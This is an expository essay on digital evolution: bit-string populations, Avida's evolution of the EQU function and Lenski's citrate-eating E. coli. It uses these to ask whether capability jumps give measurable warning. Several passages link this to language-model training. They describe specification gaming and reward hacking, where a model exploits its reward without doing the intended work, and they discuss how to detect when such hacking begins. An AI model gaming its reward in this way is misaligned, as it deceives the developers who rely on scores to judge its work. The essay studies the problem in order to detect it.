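# What digital evolution shows about warning signs before capability jumps

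## Selection, digital evolution and what counts as a warning

In digital evolution, computer programs, simulated creatures or robot controllers evolve inside a computer through copying, variation and selection. Biologists use it to study evolution with generations that can take seconds, and engineers use it to search for designs they could not work out by hand. Since everything happens in software, an experimenter can save every individual, trace its ancestors and restart the run from any earlier point.

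Populations in digital evolution experiments often change little for a long time and then gain an ability quickly, which makes these experiments a good place to look for warning signs. Such a rise counts as a capability jump when it is large compared with earlier fluctuations in measured ability and short compared with the length of the run. Some jumps are welcome, as when a program starts to compute a function that its ancestors could not. In others, a program gets a high score through a trick, without doing the work the experimenter wanted. People who train AI systems see both kinds of jump and would like to know beforehand when one is coming.

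In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain how a computer supplies the ingredients of evolution. The genome is a data structure, such as a list of instructions or a row of numbers that set how a robot moves its joints. The computer copies the genome in memory, and a routine creates variation by changing a few entries at random. Selection is whatever makes some genomes leave more copies than others. The computer repeats this cycle, often for thousands of generations, and no step involves foresight.

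A variant's fitness is how fast it multiplies relative to the others. Small differences in fitness compound. If a variant leaves 5% more copies per generation than its rivals, the ratio of its numbers to theirs grows about 130-fold in a hundred generations. A lineage is the line of ancestors and descendants that leads to a given program. Biologists usually have to infer lineages from what survives, but a digital experiment can record them directly.

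### Scores and competition

The most common way to select is with a score. An engineer who wants a walking robot might write a fitness function that measures how far each simulated robot gets before it falls, then breed from the ones that got farthest. Lehman and colleagues compare this to horse breeding, where the breeder's goals decide which horses mate.

The alternative is to assign no score and let programs that contain instructions for copying themselves compete for processor time and memory. Programs that copy themselves faster, or keep their memory longer, become more common. Tierra, a system from the early 1990s, works this way. Avida, a later system, combines the two approaches. Its programs copy themselves, but they also get extra processor time for computing logic functions the experimenter has listed. Researchers call evolution open-ended when it has no fixed target and new forms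 may keep appearing.

A score only stands in for what the experimenter wants. If robots are scored by the distance they travel, one that throws itself forward in a single long dive might outscore one that takes careful steps, and selection would then fill the population with divers. Behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the experimenter wanted is called an exploit, or specification gaming. It is common enough that Lehman and colleagues make "misspecified fitness functions" one of the four groups in their collection of surprises from the field.

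Reinforcement learning, the method by which developers train many language models to solve problems, resembles selection by a score. The model produces many attempts, a reward function grades them, and an update makes the well-graded behaviour more frequent. For some learning rules the resemblance is exact. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) cites a theorem by the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin on a simple rule called cross learning, in which each reward strengthens the action that earned it. As the learning steps shrink towards zero, the frequencies of the actions follow the replicator equation of evolutionary theory,

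$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar{f}),$$

where $x_i$ is the share of behaviour $i$, $f_i$ its payoff and $\bar{f}$ the average payoff. Behaviour that does better than average grows.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient ascent on reward only approximates this equation. It also multiplies the push on each behaviour by that behaviour's current frequency, so rare behaviour gets a weaker push. This matters for warnings because the visible rise comes later in the process. If the better of two behaviours starts at 1 attempt in 1,000, the replicator equation keeps it below 10% for about two thirds of the time it takes to reach one half. Under plain gradient ascent, that share is about 99%. Behaviour that never occurs gets no push at all. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that many current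 models finish training without certain exploits that the reward would favour, because they never tried them.

### Potentiation, appearance and spread

The question "When did the ability evolve?" has at least three answers, and a bacterial experiment shows why. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's laboratory has grown twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* in a broth with a little glucose and plenty of citrate, which this species normally cannot eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population gained the ability to eat citrate with oxygen present. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) reconstructed how this happened in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*.

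Potentiation, the probability that populations restarted from a given point will evolve the ability, rose long before anything visible changed. Replay experiments estimate it by restarting evolution many times from a saved point and counting how often the outcome recurs. Replays from 270 frozen clones of different ages produced 17 citrate-eating mutants, which came from 13 clones, all from generation 20,000 or later. Blount and colleagues knew of no trait by which they could have screened for the potentiated cells, so they could identify them only through replays.

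Appearance is the moment when the first individual has the ability. In the bacteria, a single mutation produced it by duplicating a stretch of DNA, which placed a silent gene for a citrate transporter next to a switch that is active in oxygen. The new ability was weak. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, estimated its advantage at about 2%, and the new cells were still extremely rare at generation 31,500.

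Spread means that the ability goes from one individual to most of the population. Citrate eaters became dominant only after generation 33,000, once further mutations had strengthened the trait.

Each of these can be gradual or abrupt, independently of the others. Potentiation does not have to rise steadily. When Leon and colleagues put the activated transporter gene into 23 strains from before the ability appeared, it harmed 11 of them, and five lost more than 20% of their fitness. Yet the same change was probably slightly helpful in the original ancestor. So for part of its history, the population contained lineages that had evolved away from the ability.

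Population genetics explains why appearance and spread need not keep step either. Desai and Fisher, in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, consider a population of $N$ individuals, each with a chance $U$ per generation of a mutation that raises fitness by $s$. Most such mutants die out by luck while they are few; in their model a fraction $s$ of them takes hold. If helpful mutations are rare, the average wait for one that takes hold, and the time it then needs to spread, are

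$$\tau_{\text{wait}} = \frac{1}{NUs}, \qquad \tau_{\text{spread}} \approx \frac{1}{s}\ln(Ns).$$

With 10,000 programs, one helpful mutation per million copies and an advantage of 5%, it takes 2,000 generations before a helpful mutation starts to spread, and about 125 more for it to spread. Doubling the mutation rate halves the wait but doesn't change how long the spread takes.

A plot of this population's average fitness shows a long flat line and then a quick rise. The flat line doesn't help predict when the rise will come, because the chance of a successful mutant is the same in generation 1,900 as in generation 1. A complete log is more useful because it includes the mutants that fail. A mutant with the ability appears about every 100 generations, and on average nineteen of them vanish before one takes hold. An observer who saw those failures would know that mutation can produce the ability,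 but not when it will spread.

### Hit rate, false alarms and lead time

A warning sign is something measurable before a jump that appears more often when a jump follows than when none does. Its hit rate is the share of runs with a jump in which the sign came first. Its false-alarm rate is the share of runs without a jump that showed the sign. Lead time is the time between the sign and the jump.

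A high hit rate alone doesn't make a sign a useful warning, because the sign may also be common in runs that don't jump. Suppose a developer repeats a training run 100 times and 40 of the runs jump. The sign appears before 36 of the 40 jumps (90%), but also in 36 of the 60 runs that don't jump (60%). Half of the 72 runs with the sign therefore jump, so seeing it raises the chance of a jump only from 40% to 50%. Its absence is more informative, because only 4 of the 28 runs without it jump (14%).

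The result depends on the false-alarm rate and on how common jumps are to begin with.

| Runs that jump | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a jump if the sign appears | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 60% | 50% | 14% |
| 40% | 90% | 10% | 86% | 7% |
| 2% | 90% | 60% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 16% | 0.2% |

Even when the good sign in the last row appears, it is wrong five times out of six, because the many runs without a jump give it so many chances to be a false alarm. Jumps can be rare in real populations too. None of Lenski's other eleven populations had evolved the ability to eat citrate after 70,000 generations (Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, 2020, *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*).

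Looking only at cases that jumped can easily make these rates wrong. Ecologists have long searched for general signs that a lake or a fish stock is about to collapse, chiefly rising variance and rising autocorrelation (the tendency of each measurement to resemble the previous one). In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations that could collapse by chance, under conditions that never got worse. The population collapsed in 266 of 1,000 runs, and the supposed warning signs were more common before those collapses than in the simulations as a whole.

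A population that crosses the threshold by luck has to get there through a series of steps in the same direction, which looks like a trend. But at the time of the forecast, a population partway through such a series would probably still have recovered. A fair test therefore starts from every occurrence of the sign and checks what came next. Boettiger and Hastings point out that replicated experiments avoid the problem because the runs without a collapse stay in the sample. Digital evolution is attractive as evidence mainly because extra runs are easy to do, including the ones in which nothing happens.

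An observer must also choose how sensitive to make the alarm. A more sensitive alarm catches more jumps but also raises more false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) measured this trade-off. With the false alarm rate held at 5%, rising variance caught 25% of crashes in a simulated ecosystem, and about 5%, no better than chance, in tests modelled on a laboratory population of water fleas and on an ice-core record. A method that fitted an explicit model of the approaching collapse caught 61%, 34% and 100% respectively. These figures don't transfer to evolving programs, where a new ability may arrive without any slow deterioration beforehand, but they do suggest that an observer who knows the mechanism can get far more out of the same data.

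A warning has to come early enough for someone to act on it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, puts the warning at 30 to 100 training steps before the reward curve visibly breaks in most failed runs. The model's outputs become less varied, or the rewards within a group of attempts become nearly identical. That is the hit rate for failed runs, but an engineer deciding whether to stop a run also needs to know how many healthy runs show the same signs.

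Lead time also depends on how the onset is defined, so two detectors scored against different onsets can have very different lead times on the same run. For reward hacking, the name for exploits that a model learns in reinforcement learning, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploit the reward. The first exploit may appear far earlier, even before reinforcement learning starts, so a sign that precedes this onset by 50 steps may still come long after it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead defines the onset as the earliest step at which the training reward has drifted from a cleaner reward and the shortcut has become common enough in the outputs. Because this date depends on the cut-offs, the procedure tries twelve pairs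 of them and keeps the most frequent date.

### What the observer measures

Some researchers doubt that open-ended systems can give useful warning. In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue that such systems are inherently unpredictable, whereas a reward function gives some basis for prediction because highly rewarded behaviour is more likely to appear. That basis is weaker than it sounds, because an exploit is also highly rewarded behaviour, yet it still surprises the people who wrote the reward.

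The argument about open-ended systems rests on a definition from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024). A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are harder to predict from any fixed moment, yet a longer record of its past improves an observer's predictions. The first condition makes open-ended systems unpredictable by definition, so it cannot establish what happens in a given experiment. The second condition leaves room for warnings. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on what the observer has seen. An observer can notice that a new ability has become more likely without foreseeing what it will look like.

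The question is whether selection produces warning signs of new abilities and exploits, and which measurements would reveal them. In the citrate population, someone tracking the total number of cells would have noticed little before generation 33,000. A sensitive enough search for citrate eaters could have found them some 1,500 generations earlier. Replays could have detected raised odds of evolving citrate use in clones from generation 20,000, but this would have taken months of work and produced a positive result from only 13 of 270 clones.

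## Long plateaus and sudden rises in the simplest evolving populations

Some digital populations are so simple that an experimenter can count every possible genome before the run starts and estimate how long each plateau will last. This makes them useful for checking whether a plateau contains any sign of the rise that ends it. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen (1999) describe one such run in *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*. Each genome is a string of 30 bits in three blocks of ten. Only one of the 1,024 possible patterns in each block is correct. A string's fitness is the number of correct blocks, so a block with nine of its ten bits right adds nothing to fitness.

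These rules determine how many strings have each fitness. A string with fitness 2 has two correct blocks and one wrong block, which can hold any of 1,023 patterns. Any of the three blocks can be the wrong one, so there are 3 × 1,023 = 3,069 such strings. The same reasoning gives 3 × 1,023² strings with fitness 1 and 1,023³ with fitness 0.

| Fitness | Number of strings | Share of all strings |
|---|---|---|
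| 0 | 1,070,599,167 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 3,139,587 | 0.29% |
| 2 | 3,069 | 0.0003% |
| 3 | 1 | about one in a billion |

The population starts as 250 random strings. In each generation the computer draws 250 parents with probability proportional to fitness and copies them. It flips each bit of each copy with probability 0.005, so about 86% of copies are unchanged.

In the published run, every string has fitness 0 until about generation 20, when one string gets a block right. The other strings still have fitness 0 and leave no offspring, so its descendants take over at once. Around generation 60 a string with two correct blocks appears, and by generation 70 the population has settled at the new level. Average fitness then stays flat for a hundred generations. The single best string appears around generation 170, and by generation 200 the population has settled at its final level.

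Crutchfield and van Nimwegen call this pattern epochal evolution. It resembles punctuated equilibrium, which palaeontologists proposed in the 1970s after finding that many fossil species barely change for long periods and then change quickly. Aguirre, Catalán and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces* that the rapid phase in the fossil record may last a few hundred thousand years, and that more than one mechanism could produce the pattern. The resemblance is therefore not evidence of a common cause. Programs in Avida also gain abilities in steps, but the experimenter rewards some of the intermediate stages.

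### What changes while fitness stays flat

The genomes keep changing during a plateau. Once a string has two correct blocks, a flip in any of those 20 bits breaks a block, but the other ten bits can change without breaking either one. Most of these changes are neutral mutations, which leave fitness the same. Along any surviving lineage, one of the ten bits flips about once every 20 generations (10 × 0.005 = 0.05 flips per generation). That is about five changes over the hundred-generation plateau, none of which shows in a plot of fitness.

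A neutral network is a set of equally fit genomes connected by single mutations. The 3,069 strings with fitness 2 form three such networks of 1,023 strings, one for each choice of the unfinished block. In each network, only ten strings are one flip away from the best string. The population drifts through the network until a copy of one of these ten gets the right flip. Several flips at once can also produce the best string, but if the unfinished block is equally likely to hold any wrong pattern, about 98% of discoveries come from strings with nine of that block's ten bits already right.

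An older explanation of plateaus, from the biologist Sewall Wright, is that the population is stuck on a local peak, where all the neighbouring genomes are less fit. Fitness stays flat until a rare series of mutants crosses the valley to a higher peak. In *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999) calculated the waiting times for crossing a valley and for escaping along a neutral path. The neutral path is faster by orders of magnitude, because the genomes along it are as fit as the rest of the population. Genomes in a valley leave fewer offspring, so their lineages usually die out within a few generations, and a lineage can cross only if it acquires all the remaining mutations before then. The wait therefore depends much more on the number of mutations needed to cross the valley than on how unfit the genomes in it are.

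The two kinds of plateau can look identical on a plot of fitness, but an observer could tell them apart from a record of the genomes. A population on a peak stays clustered around one genome, while a population on a neutral network wanders. The observer would then know whether to look for unfit mutants partway across a valley or neutral variants close to a link.

These plateaus also depend on the population being small. If it had well over a billion strings instead of 250, nearly every possible string would be present from the start. Average fitness would then climb smoothly to its final level within a few generations, because the fittest strings would already exist and would only have to multiply.

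### Why the length of the wait is unpredictable

For the last step, from two correct blocks to three, the chance per generation that a successful string appears is a product of four numbers. van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1998), in *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, derived the formula for a close relative of this problem in which the blocks have to be completed in order. With only one block left, the order makes no difference:

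$$c = M\,P\,a\,\pi .$$

Here $M$ is the population size, 250, and $P$ is the share of strings at the current best level, about 0.82. Most of the other strings are offspring in which a mutation has broken a block. The chance that copying completes the missing block is $a = (1-0.995^{10})/1023$, or about 1 in 21,000. The chance that the new string's descendants spread instead of dying out is $\pi$, roughly $1-e^{-2\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the relative gain in average fitness. For this step, $\gamma$ is 0.43 and $\pi$ is 0.57.

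Multiplied together, these give $c \approx 0.0056$, or one chance in about 180 per generation. If that chance stays constant, the probability that the plateau lasts longer than $t$ generations is

$$(1-c)^t \approx e^{-ct}.$$

The average wait is $1/c$, about 180 generations, and the standard deviation is about the same. One run in twenty would leave the plateau within 9 generations, half would leave within about 125, and one in twenty would still be there after 540. So waits in the middle 90% of runs vary by a factor of nearly 60, even though every run has the same settings. The hundred-generation plateau in the published run is well within this range.

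As in Desai and Fisher's model, the average remaining wait does not depend on how long the plateau has already lasted. Here it is always 180 generations. In *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks*, Wilke derived the average plateau length in the same way for a different set of bit strings, multiplying the chance that mutation creates a better type by the chance that that type spreads. The predictions agreed well with simulations, except at mutation rates so high that finding the next level was no longer rare.

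The spread between real runs fits this account too. van Nimwegen and Crutchfield ran their version 500 times at each of several settings and counted how many strings the computer had to score before the best one appeared. With eight blocks of eight bits, the average was 530,000 and the standard deviation was 210,000, or 40% of the average. If the total were the sum of eight independent waits of equal average length, the standard deviation would be $1/\sqrt{8}$, or 35%, of the average. With four blocks of ten bits, the measured figure was 53%, compared with a calculated 50%. Unequal waits increase the spread slightly, and both measured figures are slightly higher than the calculated ones.

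The chance is only approximately constant, and the way it varies is relevant to anyone looking for warning signs. Strings in a population this small are close relatives, so their free blocks resemble one another, and the number of blocks near the missing pattern varies over time from many to none. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen warn that this kinship can change the average wait significantly.

The number of strings with nine of the missing pattern's ten bits right is a warning sign of a discovery, and it can rise while fitness stays flat. On average, only about two of the 250 strings are this close, and the chance of a discovery in any one generation is about 1%. If drift happened to bring the number to 50, the chance would rise to about 21%. But counting these strings requires already knowing the pattern that the search is supposed to find.

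Genetic diversity is easier to measure without that knowledge. Aguirre and colleagues report that simulated populations of evolving RNA molecules pick up neutral mutations and grow more diverse before they switch to a fitter shape. They describe a similar order of events in influenza A, whose genetic diversity expands before strains emerge that escape the immune system. However, diversity is likely to give many false alarms, because high diversity mainly shows that the last takeover was some time ago. A takeover wipes out most diversity, since the whole population then descends from one individual, and diversity builds up again whether or not another rise is near.

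### Discoveries that fail

In the runs by van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, the best fitness in each generation often jumps up for a few generations and falls back, several times in some plateaus, before a rise finally holds. Each brief jump happens when a better string appears and then dies out through bad luck or a harmful mutation.

Blips from failed attempts are less likely to precede a takeover when the new string has a larger advantage. At the last step of the 30-bit problem, a new string has a 57% chance of spreading. If each attempt is independent, only 43% of takeovers follow at least one failed attempt, so more than half would occur without this warning sign. In the eight-block problem at a mutation rate of 0.005, a string that moves from fitness 7 to fitness 8 gains a much smaller advantage over its rivals. The same formula gives it an 18% chance of spreading, so failed attempts would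 precede about 82% of takeovers.

An observer therefore gets more warning from the log of small improvements than of large ones, which is a problem if the large ones are the main concern. A failed attempt is also poor evidence of when a successful one will come, although the wait may be somewhat shorter than usual because close relatives of the lost string may still be one flip away.

### How fast a new string takes over

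Once a better string gets established, its spread is much easier to predict. A string with fitness 3 has 1.5 times as many offspring as a string with fitness 2, but it has ten more bits that mutation can spoil. The ratio of the two types therefore grows each generation by a factor of

$$\frac{3 \times 0.995^{30}}{2 \times 0.995^{20}} = 1.5 \times 0.995^{10} \approx 1.43 .$$

One string against 249 takes $\ln 249 / \ln 1.43$, or about 15 generations, to reach equal numbers. Another 15 or so would bring the ratio to 249 to one, but the real population settles with about 63% of its strings at fitness 3 because mutation keeps breaking blocks. The whole takeover still takes a little under 30 generations, which agrees well with the published run, where it lasted from about generation 170 to generation 200. The earlier rise from fitness 1 to fitness 2 was quicker because the growth factor there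 is 1.9.

This leaves some lead time, and more of it if the observer tracks the best score instead of the average. A single string with fitness 3 raises the best score at once, but it raises the average by only 0.005. The average on this plateau is 1.81, and it fluctuates by chance by about 0.03 from one generation to the next. The new strings take about eight generations to raise it by three times that amount, and by then the takeover is six generations from its halfway point. The best score gives roughly 14 generations of notice, but with a false alarm in 43% of cases. An observer who looked only every 50 generations could miss the whole rise.

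The best score in a population isn't always a better warning sign than the average. In one of the models that Wilke studied, all viable strings copy themselves at the same rate and the rest can't copy themselves at all, so no string can ever beat the current best. Average fitness still rose in steps in simulated populations of 10,000 strings. Occasionally a population reached a region of genome space where fewer mutations are lethal, so more of its offspring survived and its average fitness jumped.

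### When slow recovery gives a warning

The general warning signs that ecologists look for, rising variance and rising autocorrelation, come from an effect known as critical slowing down. Take a system near a stable state, such as a fish stock near its usual size, and let $x_t$ be its distance from that state. Close to the state, its behaviour is approximately

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \text{noise}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-a^2},$$

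where $a$ (between 0 and 1) is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The number $a$ is also the autocorrelation between one measurement and the next. When $a$ is 0.5, a disturbance shrinks to 1% of its size in about 7 steps. At 0.95 it takes about 90 steps, and the variance is nearly eight times as large. As $a$ approaches 1 the system barely returns at all, and a small push can carry it off to a different state.

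The signal thus requires something that gradually weakens the pull back to the stable state. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) reviewed the evidence in *Early warning signals* and found the best support for these signals where a slow change in conditions brings a stable state and a tipping threshold together until both vanish. Yeast populations near a critical density recovered more slowly from disturbances, as did cyanobacteria under increasing light stress. In a whole-lake experiment, researchers added predatory fish to one lake, kept a neighbouring lake as a control, and saw the signals before the food web shifted. *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks* (2022) cites the prediction of failures in electrical grids as another practical success.

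Other shifts happen without the system slowing down first, because an outside shock or an unlucky run of internal chance events can move it suddenly. In one analysis of 25 abrupt climate changes during the last ice age, researchers found no slowing beforehand and attributed the changes to chance, though a later analysis reached a different conclusion. Boettiger and colleagues conclude that shifts driven by chance may be impossible to predict. They also describe systems that slow down and then change only gently, which would cause false alarms.

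The signals can even change in the wrong direction. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, simulated a species that was losing territory, which narrowed the gap between its normal population size and the size below which it collapses. As the gap shrank, populations recovered faster from small disturbances. Variance and autocorrelation dropped by more than half, which an ecologist would usually read as growing stability, but all 5,000 simulated populations had collapsed by time 871.

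The bit strings' jump in fitness is one of the shifts that chance drives. If an experimenter damages a few extra strings on the fitness-2 plateau, the excess shrinks to about 53% of its size each generation, because the fitness-2 strings outbreed the damaged ones, which have fitness 1. This rate depends only on the fitness values and the mutation rate, neither of which changes during the run. Recovery is therefore as fast at generation 165, just before the discovery, as it was at generation 80. Variance and autocorrelation should not rise either.

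Evolving populations in a changing environment can show warning signs before an abrupt shift. *Tipping points and early warning signals in the genomic composition of populations* (Aguirre and Manrubia, 2015) models a population in which small random changes to the environment alter the fitness of every genome. Most of these changes have little effect, but occasionally the population shifts abruptly to a different group of genomes. Near such a shift, its composition flickers between alternatives and takes much longer to settle. However, the model's equations give every genome with nonzero fitness some share of the population at equilibrium, so the genomes that take over are already present in small numbers and don't have to arise by a chance mutation.

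In the simplest version of the model in Barkan and Wang's *Migration feedback induces emergent ecotypes and abrupt transitions in evolving populations* (2024), two habitats exchange migrants. Each habitat has a native type that does well at home, and a generalist does moderately well in both. More migration hurts the natives by carrying them away from the habitat that suits them, and at a critical migration rate the generalist abruptly replaces them. No decline in population sizes warns of this change.

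The recovery time does give a warning. Let $k$ be the migration rate and $k_c$ the critical rate. Below $k_c$, a small group of generalists dies out at the rate $k_c - k$, which falls towards zero as migration increases. At a rate of 10% per unit of time, half of the group is gone after 7 units, and at 1%, after 69. Fluctuations in the number of generalists therefore last longer as the takeover approaches.

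An observer can measure this only if there are some generalists to watch. Barkan and Wang say that the types that will make up the coming population must already be present at low levels. They suggest this may hold in the human gut, since food keeps bringing in microbes that cannot establish themselves. A high mutation rate could also supply the missing type, or an experimenter could add it. Even then the signal would be rough, because no known early warning signal shows precisely how much time is left before a tipping point, according to *From genotypes to organisms* (2020).

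In the bit-string population, adding the future winner would not produce a warning of this kind. A fitness-3 string has the advantage as soon as it appears, so it either dies out within a few generations or starts to take over the population.

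## How Avida programs evolved a complex logic function

Avida programs can earn rewards for simpler abilities on the way to a complex one, whereas the bit strings earned nothing for an unfinished block. This gives an observer more to measure. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to record how descendants of a program that could only copy itself evolved the complex ability to test whether two 32-bit numbers match.

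An Avida program is a loop of instructions, drawn from a set of 26, that a simulated processor runs in order. Most instructions move numbers around, compare them or help to copy the program. Only nand performs logic: it takes two bits and returns 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Each run began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor, in which 15 instructions did the copying and 35 did nothing. Each new program went into its parent's cell or one next to it, and replaced whatever was there. Copying errors substituted, inserted or deleted instructions, at first causing about one mutation for every four or five offspring.

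Lenski and colleagues gave extra processor time for nine logic functions and set each reward by difficulty:

$$\text{fitness} = \text{copying efficiency} \times \prod_i 2^{n_i},$$

where the product runs over the functions that the program performs and $n_i$ is the smallest number of nand operations that function $i$ needs. The multiplier is 2 for NOT and NAND, 4 for AND and OR_N, 8 for OR and AND_N, 16 for NOR and XOR, and 32 for EQU. EQU, the matching test, has to give the right answer at all 32 positions. The shortest program that the researchers could write for it by hand had 19 instructions.

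Each run lasted 100,000 updates (Avida's unit of time), or about 16,000 generations at the ancestor's speed. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations that were also rewarded for simpler functions. It evolved in none of the 50 rewarded only for EQU, even though these tried more genotypes on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million). The researchers then withdrew the rewards for one or two simpler functions at a time, running ten populations for each of the 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, and at least once in every combination. So the evolution of EQU depended on rewards for simpler functions, but not on the reward for any particular function or pair.

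### The lineage that led to EQU

In the paper's *Supplementary Information* (2003), Lenski and colleagues list every step in one lineage up to the first EQU program. A step is a birth in which the offspring's genome differed from its parent's. EQU appeared at step 111. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful.

| Functions performed | Update at which the lineage first reached this number | Updates left before EQU |
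|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,118 | 26,332 |
| 2 | 1,289 | 26,161 |
| 3 | 2,786 | 24,664 |
| 4 | 3,939 | 23,511 |
| 5 | 9,399 | 18,051 |
| 6 | 21,032 | 6,418 |
| 7 | 22,404 | 5,046 |

The scale of the plot affects how sudden the arrival of EQU looks. Because the rewards multiply, the lineage received $2^{16}$, or about 65,000, times the ancestor's reward for performing seven functions, and the first EQU program received about 262,000 times. On a linear plot of these rewards, the first 21,000 updates look almost flat. On a logarithmic plot, EQU is the last of 13 steps that each added a function and at least roughly doubled fitness. AND_N had raised fitness eightfold at update 3,939, while the last two steps to EQU produced a net fourfold gain.

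At update 27,450, a single mutation gave a program the ability to perform EQU by replacing an input-output instruction with one that copies a number onto a stack. To find out which instructions the program used for EQU, Lenski and colleagues replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with a blank. In 35 cases, the program could no longer perform EQU. Eight of those 35 instructions came from the ancestor and 27 had evolved since, 26 of them before any program in the lineage performed EQU. The program also needed 22 of the 35 to perform simpler functions, which explains why selection had kept so many of them.

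The mutation just before the one that produced EQU disabled NAND and cut fitness by 51%. Only two individuals ever had the resulting genome, and one of them produced the first EQU program 13 updates later, or about two generations at the ancestor's speed. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in that program, EQU disappeared, so the mutation was necessary.

The new program was about 3.9 times as fit as the type that existed before the harmful step. In a well-mixed population of 3,600, that advantage would take it from one individual to half the population in about six generations. It would spread more slowly in Avida because offspring stay close to their parents. An observer who noticed the first EQU program would still have had little time before it became common.

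The other 22 populations reached EQU by different routes. Across all 23, the first EQU program appeared after 51 to 721 steps and needed 17 to 43 instructions. Depending on the population, substitutions, insertions, deletions or a small duplication completed the function. Monitoring for one particular mutation would therefore have missed most of the jumps.

### Simpler functions and longer genomes as warning signs

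The number of simpler functions a program performs is the most obvious candidate for a warning sign. The parents of the first EQU programs performed between four and all eight of these functions, with a median of seven. A warning triggered at four functions would have come before all 23 jumps. In the case-study lineage, however, it would have come at update 3,939, with 86% of the wait for EQU remaining.

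An alarm set at seven functions would have given about 5,000 updates of notice in the case-study lineage. It would have gone off before at least 12 of the 23 jumps, since at least 12 parents performed seven or more functions. If it used only the current count, it would have switched off just before the case-study jump, because the parent had just dropped from seven functions to six. An alarm tied to a single function would be even less reliable, because each of the eight functions was missing from at least one parent.

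The false-alarm rate is unknown because neither the paper nor its supplement gives the number of functions in the 27 populations that never evolved EQU. Suppose the seven-function alarm precedes exactly 12 of the 23 jumps. If 3 of the other 27 populations also reached seven functions, a population with the alarm would have an 80% chance of evolving EQU, compared with 46% for all populations. If 14 of them did, the chance would still be 46% and the alarm would have no predictive value. False alarms could well be common, because programs are rewarded for simpler functions whether or not EQU follows, and the populations without EQU had the whole run to evolve them.

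A lack of simpler functions is probably better evidence that EQU is not close, since EQU never evolved when selection did not favor them. But even this depends on the reward scheme. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, gave no extra reward for harder functions and added parasites, which can infect a host program if the two share a function. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them. Most hosts performed only one function, because each additional one exposed them to more parasites, so counting functions per program would have given little warning that EQU would evolve.

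Genome length also tended to increase before EQU evolved. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, found that Avida programs with longer genomes usually performed more functions, with a rank correlation of 0.72, but the relationship changed with population size. After 250,000 generations, the surviving populations of 10 programs had a median genome length of 35 instructions and performed a median of four functions. Populations of 10,000 had a median length of 36 but performed a median of one function.

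Genomes in the small populations grew because many slightly harmful insertions spread by chance, while those in the large populations grew through rare helpful insertions. The correlation also uses data from the ends of the runs, so it doesn't show that a genome lengthens shortly before it gains a function.

### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

A harmful mutation just before EQU is an unreliable warning sign. The last step before EQU was harmful in only five of the 23 populations, and reversing it removed EQU in only three of those. The case-study lineage also had a false alarm at update 9,582, when a mutation cut fitness by 68%. Another mutation repaired the damage eight updates later, and the lineage gained no new function.

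Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, explain why necessary harmful mutations are to be expected in Avida. As in any valley crossing, the second mutation has to occur before the first dies out, which takes about $1/s$ generations if the first reduces fitness by $s$. For mutation rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the pair therefore arises at a rate of about

$$\frac{\mu_1\mu_2}{s}$$

per individual per generation. In the EQU experiment, the chance of one particular substitution at one particular place was 0.0025/25, or one in 10,000. With 3,600 programs and $s = 0.51$, a given pair would arise about once in 14,000 generations, which is nearly the length of a run. With many possible pairs, some would turn up much sooner.

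Given the same numbers, the harmful mutation in the case study would have been hard to notice. On average, about 0.7 programs would carry any given mutation of that severity at any time, so it was not unusual for two programs to carry the necessary one. A population of 60-instruction programs also produces about 540 new substitutions per generation, most of them neutral or harmful.

The rate also depends on how often programs mutate. Cutting both mutation rates tenfold would make the wait for a given pair 100 times as long. Barton and Zuidema therefore consider such pairs unlikely in most real organisms, which have low mutation rates at each gene.

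*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) tested whether harmful mutations matter in the long run. The researchers prevented all harmful mutations in one set of Avida populations and allowed them in another. The populations with harmful mutations eventually reached significantly higher fitness. That benefit shrank or vanished when the researchers substantially raised or lowered the mutation rate.

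They also undid the harmful mutations on the winning lineages one at a time. In an account of the study, Covert reports that 50 populations, each run for 45,000 generations, produced only 36 harmful mutations that led to later gains. Eleven of those were necessary for the population's continued evolution, or about one per 200,000 generations across all the populations. Covert considers it impossible to predict which harmful mutation will matter.

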